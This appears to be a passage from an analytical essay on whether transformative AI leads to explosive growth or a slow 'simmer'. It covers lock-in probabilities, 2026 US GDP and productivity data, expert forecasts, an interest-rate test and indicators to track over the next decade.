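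Patel also thinks a simmer would make lock-in implausible, because a technology as important as the computer would still arrive every 500 years, or about fifty times in all, and each one could upend society. He points to the printing press, which led to wars, revolutions and new religious movements.

The interval rests on Patel's guess of one such technology every 50 years at 2% growth. If it were one every 200 years at that growth rate, only about twelve would arrive during the whole simmer. Slow growth might also come mostly from a rising population, as in the earlier example, where technology accounts for only 0.05 percentage points of the 0.2%. If the rate of invention depends on technological growth rather than growth in total output, one would arrive every 2,000 years, which again gives about twelve over the simmer.

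The number of inventions matters less than how often one of them topples a regime. If each has the same chance of doing so, the regime survives all of them with these probabilities:

| Chance that one invention topples the regime | Survives 12 inventions | Survives 50 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 54% | 8% |
| 1% | 89% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

Patel is right if there are fifty inventions and each has at least a 5% chance of ending the regime. If the chance is 1%, the regime will probably outlast them all. Historical evidence suggests a high figure, but it comes from societies whose rulers grew old, faced foreign rivals and depended on human soldiers. A regime run by AI would lack at least some of these weaknesses.

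New technology has changed values partly by helping some groups to outcompete others. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which brought large numbers of people together, favoured societies with strong hierarchies and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. Technology can change values in this way only when the groups start out fairly evenly matched. A regime that already controlled nearly all the wealth and weapons would normally benefit from a new technology itself, or could forbid it.

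Japan shows that rulers can keep a technology out for a long time, but that pressure from foreigners who have it can end the ban. While the country was isolated, it almost completely gave up guns. It took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign powers, so its ban could not end this way.

Technology can also change almost everything about daily life without affecting what a regime wants to preserve. Karnofsky defines lock-in by key features of a society, such as who holds power or which religion or ideology dominates. People might get new medicines, new forms of art and new planets to live on while the same group stayed in power. A society that produced fifty major inventions would be far from stagnant, but it could still be locked in.

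A long period of slow growth would also give lock-in more time to happen. Karnofsky, and Finnveden and colleagues, point out that a society can leave an open state many times, but once it enters a permanent one, it stays there. Suppose the technology for permanent control exists and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone succeeds in using it. The chance of lock-in is only 1% within a century, but 92% within 25,000 years. Even at 1 in 100,000 a year, it would be 22% over the same 25,000 years. A slowly growing civilisation might gradually get better at preventing lock-in, but it would itself need lasting institutions to keep would-be tyrants out. Patel considers only how often a locked-in regime might fall, not how often a new one might form.

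### After the discoveries run out

Lock-in and growth also need not happen at the same time. Karnofsky thinks an explosion in science and the economy could lead to technological maturity, the point at which few important inventions remain to be made. The economy would by then be close to its physical limits, and growth would fall towards zero. There would be hardly any new technology to upset the social order.

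Explosive growth might also remove many of the other things that change societies today. Karnofsky's main example is a world of "digital people", minds that run as software. They would not age, so no new generation would have to replace them, and whoever controlled the computers could monitor everything they did. If someone changed a feature that the rulers wanted to keep, the rulers could reset the whole environment. Governments might also have less reason to allow change, because most possible improvements would already exist.

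In this sequence, explosive growth leads to lock-in, but the lock-in begins as growth fades, and the economy stagnates for nearly all of the time that follows. A locked-in economy could instead keep growing slowly, since the physical limits leave room for slow growth after a short explosive burst. So someone who knew only that a civilisation had been stable for ten thousand years could guess that it had once grown explosively, but not that it was still growing fast.

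Explosive growth doesn't guarantee lock-in either. Karnofsky describes two alternatives. Competition might continue and lead to hard-working, aggressive digital beings filling the galaxy, an outcome people could predict even though no government would choose it. Or societies might deliberately protect freedom and variety, perhaps with rules that stopped anyone from locking in the future. He treats lock-in and both alternatives as serious possibilities and doesn't try to establish which is most likely.

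### "Tends to imply" as a probability

Since there can be lock-in without an explosion, Patel's claim can't be a strict implication. It can still hold as a tendency. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that explosion and simmer are equally likely to begin with, and that lock-in has a 50% chance under explosion and a 10% chance under a simmer. Then

P(explosion | lock-in) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%

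Someone who learned that lock-in was going to happen should raise the probability of an explosion from 50% to 83%. The whole effect comes from lock-in being five times as likely under explosion as under a simmer. If lock-in is easier to achieve under slow growth than Patel thinks, the effect shrinks and can even reverse. The next table keeps the 50% chance under explosion and changes the other figures:

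| Chance of lock-in under a simmer | Probability of explosion after learning of lock-in, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% | 14% |

The calculation also leaves out the other ways the future could become fixed. Suppose explosion and simmer each have a prior probability of 40%, stagnation 15% and human extinction without a successor economy 5%. Extinction always fixes the future, and Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in. If stagnation leads to lock-in half the time, then learning of lock-in raises the probability of an explosion only from 40% to 55%.

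We can't observe a future lock-in, but we can check whether someone's beliefs about it are consistent. Someone who accepts the 50% and 10% figures and thinks only explosion and simmer are possible can't put the overall chance of lock-in above 50%. If they put it at 40%, they must put the chance of an explosion at 75%. Anyone who expects lock-in but doubts that growth will explode must believe that lock-in is fairly likely under slow growth, stagnation or collapse.

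The length of the period within which lock-in happens matters even more than these starting figures. Suppose an explosion carries a 50% chance of lock-in within its first century, and that in all other centuries, on either path, the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, as before. If an explosion and slow growth start out equally likely, learning that lock-in will happen within a century raises the probability of an explosion to 98%. Learning only that it will happen within 25,000 years raises the probability to 51%, because by then a slowly growing civilisation would almost certainly have locked itself in too.

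## What current data, forecasts and markets can show

Current data on the world economy can do little to distinguish between views of growth after transformative AI, because those views mostly predict the same values for 2026. Growth of 2% or 4% this year would fit either a future in which weak links hold back growth or one in which growth becomes explosive once machines can do nearly all work. Over the next decade or so, the predictions for some measurements should begin to differ.

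### Growth in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%, as the economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the last quarter of that year. Statisticians first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then revised it to 4.3%. Investment accounted for part of the revision, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026). The next estimate is due on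 23 December.

Yearly figures are less erratic. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in 2026. It expects world growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then recover to 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Explosive growth would be about ten times as fast.

Productivity has improved more clearly. According to official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the year. It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

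AI isn't necessarily the cause of the extra 0.7 points, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, even if nobody finds a better way of working. Productivity growth of 2.2% isn't evidence of a break with the past either, since American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years.

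### How much of the growth is data centres

AI has raised investment. According to early estimates reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at 37.4%.

Much less of this ends up in American GDP, which counts only what the country produces. If a company spends $1 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians then subtract $1 billion of imports, so GDP does not change. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power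 stations. That work is done in the United States and counts towards GDP, so the boom probably still adds to GDP overall.

GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment but also add the same purchases as investment. Some accounts consider only the imports and conclude that the AI boom is slowing the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), for example, cites an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth.

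The boom also affects growth indirectly, in both directions. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of the growth in consumption to stock market gains. He also argues that data centres draw builders away from other projects, and notes that construction of other business buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

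Spending on imported chips counts towards gross world product (GWP), because the chips were produced in another country. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the additional trade in computing hardware. The IMF thinks AI investment has helped keep world growth above 3% despite the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. It also says that whether this investment will lead to faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

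Building a data centre adds to GWP even if its computers never do anything useful. An investment boom does show that companies expect to profit from AI, but not whether the profit will come from automating a few expensive tasks or from automating everything.

### From faster coding to more software

Studies that follow AI's effects from a task to a finished product are more informative. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

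Weak links would produce this pattern. Suppose coding accounts for a share s of the cost of a release, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and all the other work is 0.5. If coding output rises 2.8-fold and the other work stays the same, then

releases after / releases before = 1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

A 30% rise in releases implies that s is about 36%. Even with unlimited coding, releases could then rise by no more than 56% unless design, testing and review also sped up. This is only a rough illustration, because 180% is the top of the measured range and the elasticity is assumed.

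The lack of growth in downloads matters more for GDP than the rise in releases. If programmers release 30% more software but people use no more of it than before, the value of output may hardly change. New programs may need time to find users, though, and a count of releases doesn't measure their quality. Software is also only a small part of the economy.

The study gives good reason not to treat a 180% gain in coding as a 180% gain in output. It doesn't show that weak links will last, and people who expect explosive growth also accept that weak links exist today. Repeating the measurement every year would reveal more. Releases should start to catch up with coding if AI also takes over testing, review and design, but the gap should persist if people remain essential to those steps.

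### The dispute of 2024

Two economists' estimates from 2024 of AI's effect on productivity growth differ about tenfold. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure at about 0.7 points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the range around Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.5 to 1.3 points.

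Calculations of this kind multiply the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on each:

total gain = (share of tasks, by cost) × (average saving)

For illustration, if AI affects 5% of tasks and saves 14% on each, productivity rises by 0.7% in total, or 0.07 percentage points a year for ten years. If it affects 20% of tasks and saves 35%, the gain is 7%, or 0.7 points a year. Moderate differences in two uncertain inputs can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the result. Acemoglu thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or ones it could not yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel were more optimistic about both, though they expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

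Growth statistics can't yet settle the dispute. American output per hour has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than before. That happens to match Aghion and Bunel's figure, but most of the period came before companies used AI widely, and the 2024 estimates concern total factor productivity rather than output per hour.

A simple calculation shows how long it could take to detect such effects. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI, and that economists know what it would otherwise have averaged. For an effect to be twice as large as the statistical uncertainty, they need

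years of data = (2 × 2 / rise in yearly growth)²

| Rise in yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu | about 3,300 |
| 0.3 points | Output 4% higher by 2040 | about 180 |
| 0.7 points | Aghion and Bunel | about 33 |
| 2 points | Growth doubles from 2% to 4% | 4 |
| 28 points | Growth reaches 30% | 1 |

The second row is a projection from the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which Coey cites. Economists could detect small effects sooner by comparing companies or industries that adopt AI at different times, but within a decade only a large change would show up in national statistics.

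The low estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's ability, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. AI can now do far more, so a calculation based on the tasks it could handle in 2024 is out of date as a forecast for the 2030s. Acemoglu's figure might still be close for the first few years if companies adopt AI slowly.

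### What economists forecast

The most detailed survey of expert opinion is Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with records of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

Participants first forecast American GDP growth for 2030 and 2050 based on all their beliefs about AI. They then forecast it under three scenarios for how capable AI would be by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can do nearly all work in homes and factories faster than people. AI had to be able to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now, but participants could assume that regulation or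 habit would delay its use.

| Economists' answers | |
|---|---|
| Median GDP growth, all scenarios considered | 2.5% a year |
| Average probability of the rapid scenario | 14% |
| Median GDP growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario | 3.5% a year |
| 80% range for that forecast | 1.0% to 7.0% |

The median of 2.5% is above most official and private forecasts of around 2%. Together, the expert groups forecast growth of around 4% under the rapid scenario. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001, so even the rapid scenario is within the range of recent history.

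The table's last row gives a rough idea of how likely economists think very high growth is. If the range leaves equal chances on either side, they see about a 10% chance that growth exceeds 7% in 2050 under the rapid scenario, and a lower chance that it exceeds 30%. The scenario itself has a 14% chance, so this adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of growth above 7%. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give roughly even odds of growth above 30% this century if AI can do most or all work. The rapid scenario falls a little short of full automation, but it leaves companies twenty years to adopt the technology, so the difference between the two conditions explains only a small part of the gap.

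Economists said they were cautious because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and factories take years to build, and the population is ageing. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Those who forecast the fastest growth by 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these constraints. Some added that GDP might no longer be a useful measure if that happened.

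In their survey, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy accounted for more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. So better AI models alone are unlikely to end the argument, since many economists would still expect ordinary growth from them. O'Neill and colleagues instead think published forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists don't.

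These answers record what experts believe, and they would be the same today whether or not growth later explodes. The participants know the same history and models as everyone else, and no group has a record of forecasting an economy in which machines do most of the work. The researchers will at least be able to use the 2030 forecasts to check who best judged the early effects of AI.

### The interest-rate test

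Investors also have beliefs about the future, and they lose money if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expected explosive growth, lenders would demand more. A standard equation for this is

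r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at one and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, since people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either great wealth or extinction, and the test doesn't show which. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

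The test is also weaker than the equation suggests when investors are unsure. Take a bond that makes one fixed payment in T years, and suppose there is a probability p that growth explodes before then. In that case the payment is worth almost nothing to an owner who has become enormously rich. In every other case it is worth as much as before. The bond's price can therefore fall by at most the fraction p, and

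largest rise in the yearly real rate = −ln(1 − p) / T

| Probability of an explosion before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within ten years. They are only weak evidence of whether investors see a 10% chance of it within thirty years, because the effect on rates would be too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

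Baker reports that the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds has risen sharply, by roughly one percentage point in a year. If the whole rise were in the real (inflation-adjusted) rate and came from expectations of explosive growth, investors who had previously ignored that possibility would now have to see at least a 10% chance of it within a decade.

But there are more ordinary explanations. The ten-year rate is not adjusted for inflation, and prices rose 3.6% in the year to September, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026), partly because war has made energy more expensive. In September the US central bank raised its interest rate for the first time in three years. Large government debts may also make lenders demand higher interest.

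Baker says that most commentators attribute the bulk of the rise in interest rates to spending on AI, though he isn't sure he agrees and suggests that investors may expect the central bank to keep rates higher. Even if the commentators are right, the rise doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, because heavy borrowing to build data centres raises rates whatever the data centres later produce. Using the yield on inflation-linked bonds would rule out one of these explanations, but not the effects of borrowing.

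One theoretical objection is that investors may not have thought seriously about transformative AI, and those who have may not bet enough on rising long-term rates to correct the market. Someone who bets on an event fifteen years away may run out of money before it happens, and would collect most of the winnings when money mattered least.

Another problem is that explosive growth might not make most people rich. Workers replaced by machines could lose their wages while the owners of the machines gained. Workers who expected this would want to save more, which would push interest rates down. Average consumption growth would then be the wrong number to put into the equation.

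Interest rates become a much more reliable test once automation is under way. If machines did all the work and capital were worth one year of output, owners would earn about 95% a year after depreciation. Nobody would lend money at 5% when they could buy machines instead. Interest rates would therefore confirm that explosive growth had begun, but they might give little warning beforehand.

### What to measure over the next decade

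Some measurements should differ between the two views well before growth reaches 30%:

| Measurement | If weak links persist | If the economy is heading for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Changes slowly, and eventually falls | Rises by tens of percentage points |
| Automated tasks outside software | Increase at about the historical rate | Increase many times faster |
| Production of robots and chips | Expands until parts, power or staff run short | Doubles every two or three years while prices fall |
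| Research output per unit of computing | Falls so fast that progress does not speed up | Stays high enough for progress to accelerate |

Capital's share is the easiest to follow. American workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports as the lowest share since 1947. (The BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, which was presumably revised later.) This decline fits both views, since Jones and Tonetti also find that capital's share rises while automation is spreading. High profits can reduce labour's share even without automation. But an explosion would be unmistakable. If output grew 30% a year and total pay stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 53% to 14% in five years.

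Researchers could measure automation by fixing a list of tasks in building, nursing, mining and other work, and recording each year how much of that work companies give to machines. At the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, people's share of tasks would fall from 19% to 16% in ten years. If that share shrank by 20% a year, it would fall to 2% over the same period. A machine demonstrated in a laboratory would count only once companies found it cheaper than a person.

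Employment data are a poor substitute for such a list. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to others. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at companies that used AI, so something else may have caused it.

The prices of robots and chips matter as much as the quantities produced. Production can double quickly for a few years because companies outbid everyone else for materials and staff. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after decades of decline. This suggests that demand is growing faster than factories can expand. If machines built machines, supply would catch up and prices would fall. Measurements of price and quantity should therefore also cover power equipment, machine tools and factories.

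Research output is the hardest to measure. Laboratories' reports about their automated research mostly concern software, but growth also depends on results in medicine, materials and energy. A useful measure would compare the number of tested improvements in a field with the computing power used to find them. If computing power tripled every year and the pace of improvement stayed the same, output per unit of computing power would fall by two thirds a year. That would be strong evidence that more machine research was not enough to speed up progress in the field.

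Even clear results on all four measurements would apply only to this century. Patel's simmer scenario lasts 25,000 years, and a decade of data would cover 1/2,500 of it. Ten years of growth at 0.3% a year could be the start of a simmer, part of a decline to zero growth, or a pause before machines take over the remaining tasks.
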